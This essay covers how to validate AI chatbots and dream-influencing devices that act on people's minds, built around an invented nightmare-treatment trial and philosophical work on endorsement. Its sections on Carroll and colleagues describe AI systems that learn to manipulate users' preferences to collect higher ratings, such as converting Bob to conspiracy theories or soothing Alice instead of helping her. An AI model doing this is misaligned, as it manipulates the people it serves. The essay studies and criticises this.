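# How to check that an AI acting on people's minds serves those people

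## Systems that act on mental states and the problem of checking them

Some AI systems and electronic devices work by changing what a person feels, believes, remembers or dreams. Examples include chatbots that offer therapy or company and headbands that play sounds to people while they sleep. Validating such a system means finding out whether it gives the people it should serve an outcome they would approve of on reflection. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks grade a system's answers but leave open the question "what does interacting with this system do to the user?" The paper is conceptual and presents no data, but the gap is clear enough, since a reply can be accurate and polite and still leave its reader worse off.

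An intervention is anything the system does to change a person's mental state, such as a reply, a sound cue or a suggestion. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its effects. The intended people are those the system should benefit. The operator has to name them before testing begins, because other people's satisfaction is often easier to measure. For example, *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* reports that in research on behavioural therapy for autism, ratings of acceptability usually come from parents or the professionals who deliver the therapy, not from autistic people. A self-report is anything a person says about their own experience, state or reasons. Endorsement is a person's considered approval of a change in themselves and of how the system caused it. Before the test, the operator writes down the endorsement criterion, which is the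 rule for deciding whether the system has served a person.

### Chatbots for therapy and for company

Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* cites some industry estimates that more than 100 chatbots now focus on mental health. Some act like therapists and try to assess and manage deep distress or a crisis. Others are companions for everyday matters such as work stress or trouble sleeping.

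Tee, from the online-therapy company Talkspace, sits near the therapy end, although the company says that it provides no treatment and markets it as a "guide". Tee takes the user's typed messages as input. Talkspace trained the model on texts between its therapists and their clients, among other material, and on thousands of possible scenarios involving risks such as suicide and eating disorders. Tee should reduce the user's distress, or at least make the user readier to get help in time. Talkspace can observe the conversation, and the therapists who oversee Tee can direct a person in crisis to an emergency room or send police to check on them. Talkspace can't observe how the user feels an hour after closing the app unless the user comes back and types it.

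Ebb, a companion that the meditation company Headspace launched in 2024, listens to users' troubles, coaches them and points them to health content that might help. It aims at a milder change, helping users feel heard and cope a little better. Headspace can observe what people write, how long they stay and what they open next. But it can't tell from these records alone whether someone who talks to a companion every evening is learning to handle the evenings or losing the habit of calling friends. Headspace limits use to 30 minutes to prevent dependency, which suggests that its own clinicians do not see long use as a sign of benefit.

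### Devices that influence dreams

Most dream devices use one of two methods. Some cue a theme as the person falls asleep. Others play the sleeping person a sound that he or she learned to associate with a memory while awake.

Targeted dream incubation means prompting a sleeper to dream about a chosen theme. It uses N1, the light sleep of the first few minutes, when people have vivid images and can still take in a spoken prompt. Dormio, a hand-worn sensor with an app, automates the method. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) tested it on people taking an afternoon nap. The device tracks heart rate, skin conductance and muscle tone. When any of these changes by more than a set amount (5 beats a minute for heart rate), a timer runs for one to five minutes. A recorded voice then wakes the sleeper,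 asks for a report and adds "remember to think of a tree" before the sleeper drifts off again. This repeats for 45 minutes. Among the 13 people who slept with this prompt, an average of 70.3% of each person's reports mentioned a tree, compared with 1.4% among the 12 who slept with a neutral prompt. The experimenters did not record brain activity, so they inferred the sleep stage from the hand sensor's readings.

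The other method, targeted memory reactivation, needs preparation. A person hears a sound while learning something, and the same sound, played softly during later sleep, prompts the brain to reactivate what they learned (Lewis and Abdellahi, 2026, *Could sleep engineering be used to combat PTSD and depression?*). Schwartz, Clerget and Perogamvros (2022), in *Enhancing imagery rehearsal therapy for nightmares with targeted memory reactivation*, used it with 36 patients who had nightmare disorder, which involves recurring nightmares that cause fatigue or anxiety the next day. All the patients practised imagery rehearsal, a standard treatment in which the patient invents a better ending for the nightmare and goes over it while awake. Half of them also heard a sound during the first session, a major piano chord every ten seconds according to the University of Geneva's press release, *The major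 chord that cures nightmares* (2022).

Over the next two weeks, both groups slept at home with a headband that played the chord when it detected REM sleep, the stage with the most story-like and emotional dreams. Only the patients who had associated the chord with the new ending had a memory that it could revive. Nightmares became rarer in both groups, but significantly more so in the group with this association, and the difference remained after three months. Playing the same sound to both groups is a strength of the design. The sample is small, though, and Lewis and Abdellahi call results with the method "often inconsistent across studies".

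The technique can also serve very different purposes. Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, replayed sounds that volunteers associated with puzzles they had failed to solve. Northwestern University's *Dream engineering can help solve puzzling questions* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 participants dreamt more often of the cued puzzles, and that the solving rate for those 12 rose from 20% to 40%. Because the researchers selected this group by how they had dreamt, the increase does not show what the cue would do for someone new.

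*Dreamware* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in one room. The user first spends 15 minutes rehearsing a theme, such as a forest, amid matching sounds and scents. A patch on the forehead then records brain activity and sends it through a phone to a server, which classifies the sleep stage and triggers a speaker, a scent diffuser, coloured lights, a vibrating sofa bed and an air conditioner. The system plays spoken prompts at sleep onset and repeats the rehearsed cues during REM sleep. Fang and colleagues trained the classifier on recordings from 44 people and compared its output with expert scoring of full laboratory recordings. The classifier reached 92% accuracy for REM sleep and 63% for N1.

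In all these cases the operator can observe the sleeper's stage of sleep, when each cue is given, and what the sleeper says on waking. The operator can learn about the dream itself only from what the sleeper says.

### Why the person is a difficult witness

A navigation app is easy to check. Anyone can follow its route to the station and see whether it leads there, and the app's directions can't change where the station is.

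A system that acts on mental states lacks these advantages. Its outcomes, such as distress in a dream or relief after a conversation, occur in the person's mind and are not visible from outside. The person is therefore the main witness to them, and the only witness to the content of a dream. An operator could accept relying on the person's account if the person were independent of what is being tested, as the driver is, but the intervention acts on the same mind that later gives the account.

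A small pilot with Dormio gives a clear example. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues (2026) found that all 11 people in their analysis mentioned a tree at sleep onset, and that four of the eight who reached REM sleep mentioned one in their first REM report. For one of the 11, the only report counted as a success was of a teapot and "also the tree because I remembered I had to think of the tree". This person may have dreamed of a tree, or may have mentioned it only because of the instruction. A single rater scored the reports, and the pilot had no control group.

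Comparing prompted sleepers with an unprompted control group cannot by itself show whether the prompt changed their dreams or only their descriptions of them. In the 2023 experiment, sleepers who weren't given the tree prompt almost never mentioned trees, so the prompt clearly had an effect. But volunteers who stayed awake with a similar prompt mentioned trees in 52.4% of their reports, so an instruction to think of a tree puts trees into reports even when nobody is dreaming.

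A system can also change how people judge their own mental states. *Interfacing With Dreams* (Haar Horowitz, 2022) reports that dream incubation strengthened people's belief that they can control their dreams and reduced their complaints about nightmares. The belief is a benefit because it predicts success in nightmare therapy, but it also makes the complaints harder to interpret, since people who feel in control may complain less about the same dreams. Psychologists use the term "response shift" when people's standard for rating themselves changes, so that equal scores at different times mean different things. A companion chatbot might also distort ratings by lifting a user's mood just for the few minutes when the rating screen is open.

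Changing people's judgement can benefit them, as when good therapy teaches someone to take a bad night less seriously. But a good change and a bad one can produce the same rating, and ratings alone are not enough to decide whether the person's earlier or later judgement should take precedence.

### Four claims an operator may make

An operator who says that a system works may mean that it did what the operator planned, that people liked it, that their condition improved, or that they endorse both the result and how it was achieved. Each of these claims can be true without the next one being true.

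Dreamware so far supports only the claim about the plan. Its classifier detects REM sleep, but Fang and colleagues leave comfort, sleep quality and any effect on nightmares to later studies. A dream can also include the target theme without being pleasant. In the Dormio pilot, the rater counted any clear mention of a tree or part of one, including a dream in which "Ice is about to kill somebody" until tree vines appear.

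A system can also work as planned without improving the condition it targets. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During REM Sleep in Patients With Social Anxiety Disorder*, Borghese, Henckaerts and colleagues (2022) had 48 people give talks to a virtual jury, and for half of them paired a piano chord with the praise that followed. A headband then played the chord during REM sleep for a week at home, and the researchers could check the number of cues every night. At the end, the two groups were equally anxious. Within the group that had learnt the association, more cues and more REM sleep correlated with a calmer heart rhythm, which justifies further study but doesn't prove that the treatment helps.

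Cases where users like a system but don't improve are harder to document, because satisfied users rarely undergo a clinical check. The Hindustan Times article describes a psychology student who finds two chatbots helpful for ordering her thoughts and has cut back on in-person therapy, although her therapist does not always agree with the bots' analysis. She may well be better off, but her satisfaction doesn't prove that she is. Economides and colleagues describe how an overly affirming reply to someone in a quarrel can reinforce a mistaken reading of it, even though people tend to enjoy being agreed with.

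Even when people really improve, the part of the system that the operator credits may have contributed nothing. *Real-world reduction in nightmare frequency and distress among San Francisco first responders* describes NightWare, a smartwatch system that computes a stress index from heart rate and movement and vibrates to interrupt a nightmare. *Digital Mental Health* summarises a trial with 65 veterans in which both NightWare users and those given a sham device improved, with no significant difference between the groups.

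The gap between improvement and endorsement is an older concern in applied behaviour analysis, a family of methods for changing behaviour that therapists often use with autistic children. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* traces the field's idea of social validity to Wolf, who wanted practitioners to ask recipients whether the goals, procedures and results were acceptable. On this view, according to *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children*, an intervention that people do not find useful and acceptable has not succeeded, whatever the "objective" outcomes. Autistic adults who watched videos of one such therapy approved of the way therapists followed the child's lead but objected to the heavy emphasis on spoken language. Speech tests would not detect this objection, because it concerns the programme's goal and would remain even if a child spoke more by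 every measure. The adults were only onlookers, though, and the children might judge the therapy differently. Another weakness is that researchers often assess social validity once, after the intervention is over, as Agana, Sidener and colleagues (2026) note in *Social validity as an interactive process*.

### An invented example: sounds against nightmares

In this invented example, a company recruits 300 adults with recurring nightmares. It leaves out people with post-traumatic stress, since Lewis and Abdellahi warn that sound cues could trigger nightmares in them. Each evening the sleeper rehearses a gentler version of the nightmare while sounds play. At night a headband detects REM sleep, and an AI system chooses which sound to play, when and how loudly, to make the dreams less distressing. In the morning the sleeper rates how distressing the night was from 0 to 10 on a phone, and the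 system uses the rating to adjust its choices.

The ingredients are realistic. Besides the Geneva trial, *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* describes a study of 80 healthy volunteers. While sleeping at home, some of them heard words from their own therapy session through a wearable device, and they afterwards found the memory addressed in that session less distressing. *Understanding conscious experiences during sleep*, an editorial on dream research, lists whether more pleasant dreams also improve the next day's mood among the questions that experiments can now address.

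The system is meant to serve the 300 sleepers. Their bed partners may also welcome a quiet night, but the invented company does not test the system on their behalf.

Suppose that after a month the average rating in this invented trial has dropped from 7 to 4. The dreams may have become milder. The sounds may also disturb sleep in a way that makes people forget their dreams, or the sleepers may have got so used to bad nights that they now give a lower rating to dreams they would once have rated 7. Some may report lower ratings because they like the app. The system receives only the number, so its training rewards all of these outcomes equally. Even a sleeper who is delighted with her calm nights might object if she learned that the system had chosen a recording of her late mother's voice because it lowered her ratings.

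A validation procedure for the invented system has seven parts, in this order:

1. The company writes the endorsement criterion, which fixes what a sleeper must approve of, and at what time, for the system to have served that person.
2. It words the questions so that liking (the pleasure of the nights), wanting (the urge to have more of them) and endorsement get separate answers, and it asks about endorsement only after disclosure, which means telling sleepers exactly what the system did to them, and a washout, a period without the system.
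3. It works out how far forgetting, politeness and response shift may have distorted the answers.
4. It gathers evidence that does not rest on the sleepers' word, such as the headband's record of awakenings.
5. It compares the sleepers with people in a sham condition, which feels like the intervention but lacks the part under test, and recruits enough of both to detect a difference that matters.
6. It reserves held-out measures, which serve only for checking and never for training, so that a system that has merely learnt to raise ratings does not pass.
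7. It decides, by thresholds that it set before seeing the results and within the regulation that applies, whether to use, restrict or withdraw the system.

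## Whose judgement counts, and at what time

In the invented nightmare trial, the company first has to write the endorsement criterion. The criterion has to specify who judges and when, because changing either can turn a failure into a success without improving a single night.

### The people the system should serve

Many people besides the user may want something from a system that acts on the user's mental states. A family may want a calmer household, an employer rested staff, an insurer fewer claims, and the operator customers who stay. These wishes often, but not always, agree with the user's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, expect developers to have strong economic incentives that will often conflict with users' well-being. They raise this only as an additional concern. Most of their paper assumes a designer who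 cares only about the user's welfare, and it finds serious problems even then.

Whoever pays for a system can be satisfied with it even if its users are no better off. Suppose that, in the invented example, an insurer pays for the headbands and renews the contract if fewer sleepers claim for nightmare treatment. Claims will fall if the sleepers recover, but also if they lose hope and stop going to the doctor. An employer who pays for the headbands and counts sick days would be content with a system that made staff sleep heavily, even if they still had the nightmares and dreaded going to bed.

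Parents who rate a therapy for their autistic child may love the child and still approve of something the child dislikes. Relatives can also push an adult into treatment. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, discuss the ethics of deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. They want it to be clear that patients join a trial for their own reasons, not because of pressure from a partner, family or carers.

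The operator has to name the intended people before the test because otherwise it can pick them to fit the results. If the sleepers in the invented trial are as distressed as before but their partners report quieter nights, the company could announce that its product improves sleep at home. With five groups to choose from, there is a fair chance that one will show an improvement by luck. After naming the sleepers, the company can still set a limit on harm to others, such as a sound that wakes the partner every night, but it can't treat partners' better sleep as making up for sleepers' bad nights.

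### Four moments at which the same person can judge

Once the company has decided that the sleepers' judgement counts, it has to decide which of each sleeper's judgements, made at different times, to use. Before the first night, a sleeper's judgement is free of the system's influence, but she has no experience of the system. During the month of use, she has that experience, but the system is acting on her while she judges it. On the morning after the last night, her memory is fresh, though the system may still be affecting her mood. After several weeks without the system, its direct effects have faded, but so have some of her memories, and any lasting change in her standards remains.

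These verdicts can conflict even if the person makes no mistake. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learnt that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but when she made the first request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

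The operator could check whether Alice got what she originally wanted, but this may not avoid the conflict if she no longer wants it. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* distinguishes a satisfied desire from a feeling of satisfaction. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, even if the person feels no pleasure or doesn't know about it. An operator can therefore check some goals without asking how anyone feels. But the article treats the case as unclear when the person has lost the desire by the time the desired thing happens. If someone wanted in March to stop waking at night but no longer minds waking by June, it is hard to say how much the March goal is then worth to her.

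### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues state the difficulty mathematically. The usual model for an AI system that learns by trial and error is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

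Using a single reward function assumes that the person's way of judging never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is the state before action $a$ and $s'$ is the state after it. Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including whatever affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$. The same event can therefore get different scores, depending on the person's cognitive state when they judge it.

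Their main example is Bob. At each step an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives each showing −100, and influenced Bob gives it +100. Assume that doing nothing scores 0, which fits the results that Carroll and colleagues report. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

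| Who scores all three steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Doing nothing throughout gives 0 in every row.

The middle row shows why scoring by the current self rewards influence. The first showing loses 100 points, the second recovers them and the third puts the total above zero. A system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing from converting Bob, but one that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting him and keeping him that way. The system needs no intention to manipulate, because Bob's preferences are one more thing its actions can change.

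Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second cannot return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than the best average it can earn without doing so, then over a long enough period the best policy always includes the change. It is enough that the changed person is easier to please. The morning ratings in the invented nightmare trial create this incentive, because a system that makes a sleeper less demanding in the first week collects better ratings for the rest of the month.

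Scoring by the final self is even worse. It leaves Bob's first objection out of the total, so converting him raises the score even if there is only one step.

Scoring by the initial self gives the right answer for Bob, but it can go wrong in other cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained on Charlie's initial judgement of good replies would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to doubt them on his own. Similarly, if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the system would score best by keeping him one, and by converting him again if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In the nightmare example, a sleeper may at first want never to think about the accident she dreams of. Judged by that wish, imagery rehearsal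 fails on the first evening, because it requires her to go over the dream while awake.

The initial self can also set a goal that makes the later self miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he does, he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10. If only the initial self's judgement counts, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever.

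Carroll and colleagues compare these three ways of scoring with five others:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or cause lasting unhappiness |
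| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves that natural development unchanged | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
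| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | May allow nothing except inaction |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This protects every version from harm, but natural Bob objects to every showing, so the only policy that passes in his case is to do nothing.

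Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems wrong in at least one example or is so cautious that it forbids useful help. The examples are toy problems with made-up numbers, so they show that these failures can happen, not that they are common. But the model also assumes that the designer knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they change, and a real operator knows much less.

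The numbers alone may not be enough to judge whether an influence is good, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. In the nightmare example, a sleeper might dread her first rehearsal and score it −100, then come to value the later ones at +100. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet most people would call this successful therapy. An operator therefore needs to know how the change came about as well as how people score it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no direct way to record what people think of being changed. An operator can collect this information by asking people whether they endorse the change.

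### "You will be glad I did it"

An operator may answer that the later self is simply better informed. People hesitate before therapy and thank the therapist afterwards, so why not trust the thanks? Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines this argument as people apply it to their own choices. In full it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I made it, and my gladness will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
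2. If I expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and I will not be in a worse position then to know or evaluate things, I should have that preference now.
3. Therefore I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. Therefore I should make it.

Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened. It doesn't mean feeling happy.

The conditions in the first premise already exclude some cases. Harman imagines a drug that distorts a person's perception, so that she makes choices that seriously harm her and is happy with them the whole time. She can predict that she will be glad she took it, but this gives her no reason to take it. An operator whose system lifts people's mood just as they give their verdict is relying on this kind of gladness.

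Harman mainly objects to the second premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. What it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people's characters develop and they come to love new people. The premise is tempting because a similar principle may hold for beliefs. If I know that I will be better informed tomorrow, I have reason to treat my future self as an expert, since in forming beliefs we always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change overnight.

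Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that the child exists, but she should still wait. The girl's later preference is reasonable because of her love for a particular child, and at fourteen she doesn't yet have that reason. Harman's other main example, parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, is more controversial because she assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Her objection to the second premise needs only one of these examples, since a single counterexample refutes a general principle.

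If the girl waits and has a child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so the argument supports both having a baby now and waiting. Choosing the option that would make her more glad doesn't solve the problem, because a person can be more glad of the worse choice. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. Love will make her intensely glad if she has the child, whereas she will feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible if she doesn't. An operator who compares two systems by how enthusiastic their users are could choose the worse one for the same reason.

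Harman still counts future gladness as a reason to think a choice right, unless something defeats it. When she stays at home to work on a paper because she expects to be glad of it the next day, her reasoning is good, because the fact that makes working the better choice will also make her glad. Her partial list of defeaters includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, love for someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Someone who has grown fond of a companion chatbot may be glad to have met it in the way people are glad to have met a friend, and that gladness is then weak evidence that her life has gone better with it.

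Harman's argument concerns people who choose for themselves, whereas an operator changes other people. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when the prediction "you'll be glad I did it" can make it permissible to treat someone in a certain way. She retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who said that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and who was grateful for it. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted this gratitude.

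She then considers a case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. The patient later approves of both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her approval irrelevant. When asked why the treatment was permissible, the psychiatrist answers that she will be glad of it. When asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he gave her the treatment, which explains what caused her approval but doesn't justify treating her.

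Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Every value has some cause, and many people are rightly grateful for piano lessons they hated as children. In her view, how much the approval justifies depends on how the treatment produced it. If the treatment simply implanted the approval, it justifies very little. If the person developed new values over time and can give reasons for them that don't depend on the treatment, the approval deserves more weight.

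Howard also separates endorsement from acceptance. Suppose a parent gambles with a child's college fund on slot machines and wins four times the money. The child may be happy to accept the result without thinking that the parent was right to gamble. An operator that asks people only whether they are pleased with the result will miss this difference.

She herself thinks "you'll be glad I did it" goes wrong because it covers only one possible future. Someone deciding for another person should consider how that person would feel in all the relevant futures, including those in which nobody intervened. In the clown's case, his father took away many of the lives he could have led, and people often adjust their preferences, without noticing, to the options they have left. The son's gratitude may therefore be hard to distinguish from making the best of a bad situation.

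A trial can provide part of the comparison Howard wants if the company also asks people in its sham condition whether they are glad of how they spent the month. If they are just as glad as the other sleepers, the others' gladness doesn't count in the system's favour. One part of Howard's argument doesn't apply here, because she writes mainly about parents, who have to shape their children's values before the children can agree to it. The 300 sleepers are adults, and the company can ask for their agreement first.

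### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers have debated a version of this problem in relation to nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without taking any away, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea popular, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that people's judgements are often not settled enough for this test. Someone who eats cake today and tomorrow wishes they were thinner may not regard the cake as a mistake. A planner who decides that the wish to be thinner is the person's real preference replaces the person's judgement with the planner's own.

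Sunstein replied that the test works reasonably well when people have a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them act on it, as a navigation app helps a driver. It also works reasonably well when people agree that they have a problem with self-control and want help with it. But it gives no single answer when the nudge itself shapes the preference by which people later judge it, or when they would be content with either outcome. For such cases, Sunstein suggested investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people actively choose.

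Systems that change moods and dreams can easily create the preferences people use to judge them. An operator can make its system easier to check by asking people to state a goal before they start. Judging a system against an earlier goal is harder for a general-purpose companion chatbot than for a system that treats nightmares, because people with nightmares usually have a complaint already and the chatbot's users may not.

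A goal stated beforehand may still be badly informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about transformative experiences, which change people in ways they can't fully imagine in advance. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) considers the argument that pregnancy and parenthood are like this, and that a woman therefore can't decide rationally whether to become a mother. Harman denies that they are, and argues that even if they were, a woman could rely on what others tell her about the value of these experiences. She then discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

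The objection also applies to dream devices. Someone who has never slept with the headband can't know what a month of steered dreams is like, and enthusiastic current users may be poor guides. The invented company could let new sleepers read accounts by people who have completed a washout and know exactly what the system did to them. It should include accounts by people who gave up halfway, since their experience may be what a newcomer most needs to hear about.

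### A patient who chose his own mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a case in which doctors had to decide which version of a patient to ask. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had received electrodes for deep brain stimulation three years earlier. The stimulation relieved his movement problems but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. A mood stabiliser didn't help. Mania and its milder form are among the most common psychiatric disorders after this operation, according to the systematic review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*.

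When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement problems became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. No intermediate setting gave him both clear judgement and mobility. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward in a manic state, able to move about and manage everyday tasks. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off and let him decide in that state. He chose the stimulation and the mania, and a legal order then committed him to the ward, as he wished.

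The doctors thus let the man decide at a time when the stimulation was not affecting him. Real-time scoring would have let him judge his mania while he was manic. Yet while competent, he chose a condition in which he would lose the authority to decide. If he also preferred stimulation to the nursing home while manic, he favoured it in both states, and the choice would meet even the strict test of unambiguous desirability. The problem of unimaginable experiences was also smaller for him than for most people, because he had lived in both conditions.

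It is less certain that he endorsed the outcome in Howard's sense. He may have preferred mania to being bedridden without approving of either. The doctors still had good reason to follow his choice. An operator in a similar position could claim to have respected a person's decision, but the decision alone would not show its system had served that person well.

Philosophers disagree about why the patient's choice mattered. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, reports that Kraemer bases her reading on authenticity more than autonomy, while Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy. Richter finds these interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relies on the testimony of a single patient. The disagreement could affect the timing of a test. If autonomy matters most, the operator should ask when the person can reason best,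 but if authenticity matters most, the operator should perhaps ask when the person feels most like himself, which might be with the stimulation on.

Leentjens and colleagues, in their later article, say that the important question is whether patients find a change in their identity disruptive or liberating, not whether stimulation causes one. By identity they mean a person's values, roles and self-understanding, which divorce and bereavement also change. The question is sensible, but a manic patient may well feel liberated, so it still matters when someone asks it.

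The case suggests that a sleeper in the nightmare trial should be able to withdraw permission at any time, whatever state she is in, because stopping is safe and the company has no right to continue against her will. If she wants to give the system more freedom than she first allowed, she should decide after some time without the headband. The Parkinson's patient lost his ability to move during such a pause, whereas a sleeper may only have some bad nights.

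### Consent and limits on the means

People differ in how much control they have over a treatment while it is happening. Leentjens and colleagues point out that patients can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on their doctor for the settings of a brain stimulator. The invented sleepers are in between. They can refuse to wear the headband on any given night, but they can't object to a particular sound while they are asleep. They therefore have to give permission beforehand, and it has to be specific enough to cover what the system might do.

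In *A Dream Engineering Ethic*, published by the MIT Media Lab, the dream researchers Horowitz, Maes and Carr promise not to help induce any dream that a person has not expressly asked for and consented to. They say their tools should teach people something and then become unnecessary, so that nobody becomes dependent on them. They also promise not to build technology that tells people what their dreams mean, not to replace abilities people already have, and to disturb natural sleep as little as possible.

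These are voluntary principles, and the three researchers admit that they can do little to control how others use a tool, especially one with open-source designs. The principles also don't say how much disturbance is too much or how anyone would detect dependence. An operator has to turn them into limits that it can check. The invented company might agree the following with each sleeper before the first night:

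- The system may play only sounds that the sleeper has heard and approved. It may not use the voice of anyone she knows unless she has asked for it.
- The headband must not record more than two extra awakenings a night, on average, compared with the week before the trial.
- The system must stop cueing after a month, and the company must not urge her to continue.
- No sound may be loud enough to wake a partner regularly.

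The number of awakenings is invented, and setting a real one would need medical advice. The form of the limits matters more than the number, because the company can check each limit using its records, the headband or the partner, without relying on how pleased the sleeper is. The first limit would have ruled out the recording of the late mother's voice. If the company had asked the sleeper first, she might have agreed to the recording or been appalled by it. After a month of calm nights, it would be harder to know which answer was really hers.

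### A criterion for the nightmare example

With the people, the times and the limits settled, the invented company can write its endorsement criterion. A sleeper counts as served only if all three of these conditions are true:

1. Four weeks after the last sound, she has reached the goal that she set before the first night.
2. At that time, after the company has told her exactly what the system played, when, and why it chose those sounds, she endorses both the change in herself and the way the system brought it about.
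3. At no time did the system cross a limit that she and the company had set beforehand.

The goal should describe what the sleeper wants from her own life, for example to go to bed without dread on most nights. The company has to agree with her in advance on how it will score the goal. The four-week washout is also an assumption. It has to be long enough for direct effects such as a better mood to fade, but not so long that the sleeper loses what she has learnt. The Geneva trial suggests that such learning can outlast the cues. A benefit that vanishes as soon as the headband is off would fail this criterion, although it might be worth having for someone who is happy to wear the device for years. The company would have to write a different goal for that person and say so before the test.

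Requiring a goal from before the trial takes the initial self's judgement into account. It prevents the company from counting a sleeper as a success merely because the system has taught her to be content with less. But it also gives the criterion some of the rigidity that Carroll and colleagues found in initial reward. Suppose a sleeper wanted to stop having nightmares, and still has them, but they no longer frighten her. She may have gained more than she hoped for, yet the criterion counts her as not served. The company should report people like her as a separate group so that nobody mistakes them for people who gained nothing. Rewriting their goals afterwards would bring back the problem that the requirement is meant to prevent.

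The second condition gives the later self a veto. It follows Howard in asking for endorsement and not just acceptance, and Harman in treating later approval as evidence that can be defeated by other facts. Two such facts are a lingering mood, which the washout addresses, and misleading information, which the disclosure addresses. Neither safeguard can deal with a lasting change in the sleeper's values. If the system has made her like being steered, she will still like it four weeks later, and she will approve with full knowledge of the facts. Asking the sham group the same question may reveal that the system has changed what people approve of, but it can't settle whether the old values or the new ones were better.

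The criterion resembles ParetoUD with only two judges, since both the earlier and the later self must be satisfied. The sleeper's verdicts during the month, when the system has most influence over her, don't count, except that she can stop whenever she likes. The criterion is less likely than ParetoUD to forbid everything, because a person with nightmares and the same person after successful treatment will usually agree that fewer nightmares are better. It will still miss some people whom the system helped. The company accepts this because it stands to gain from the opposite mistake, counting people as helped when they weren't.

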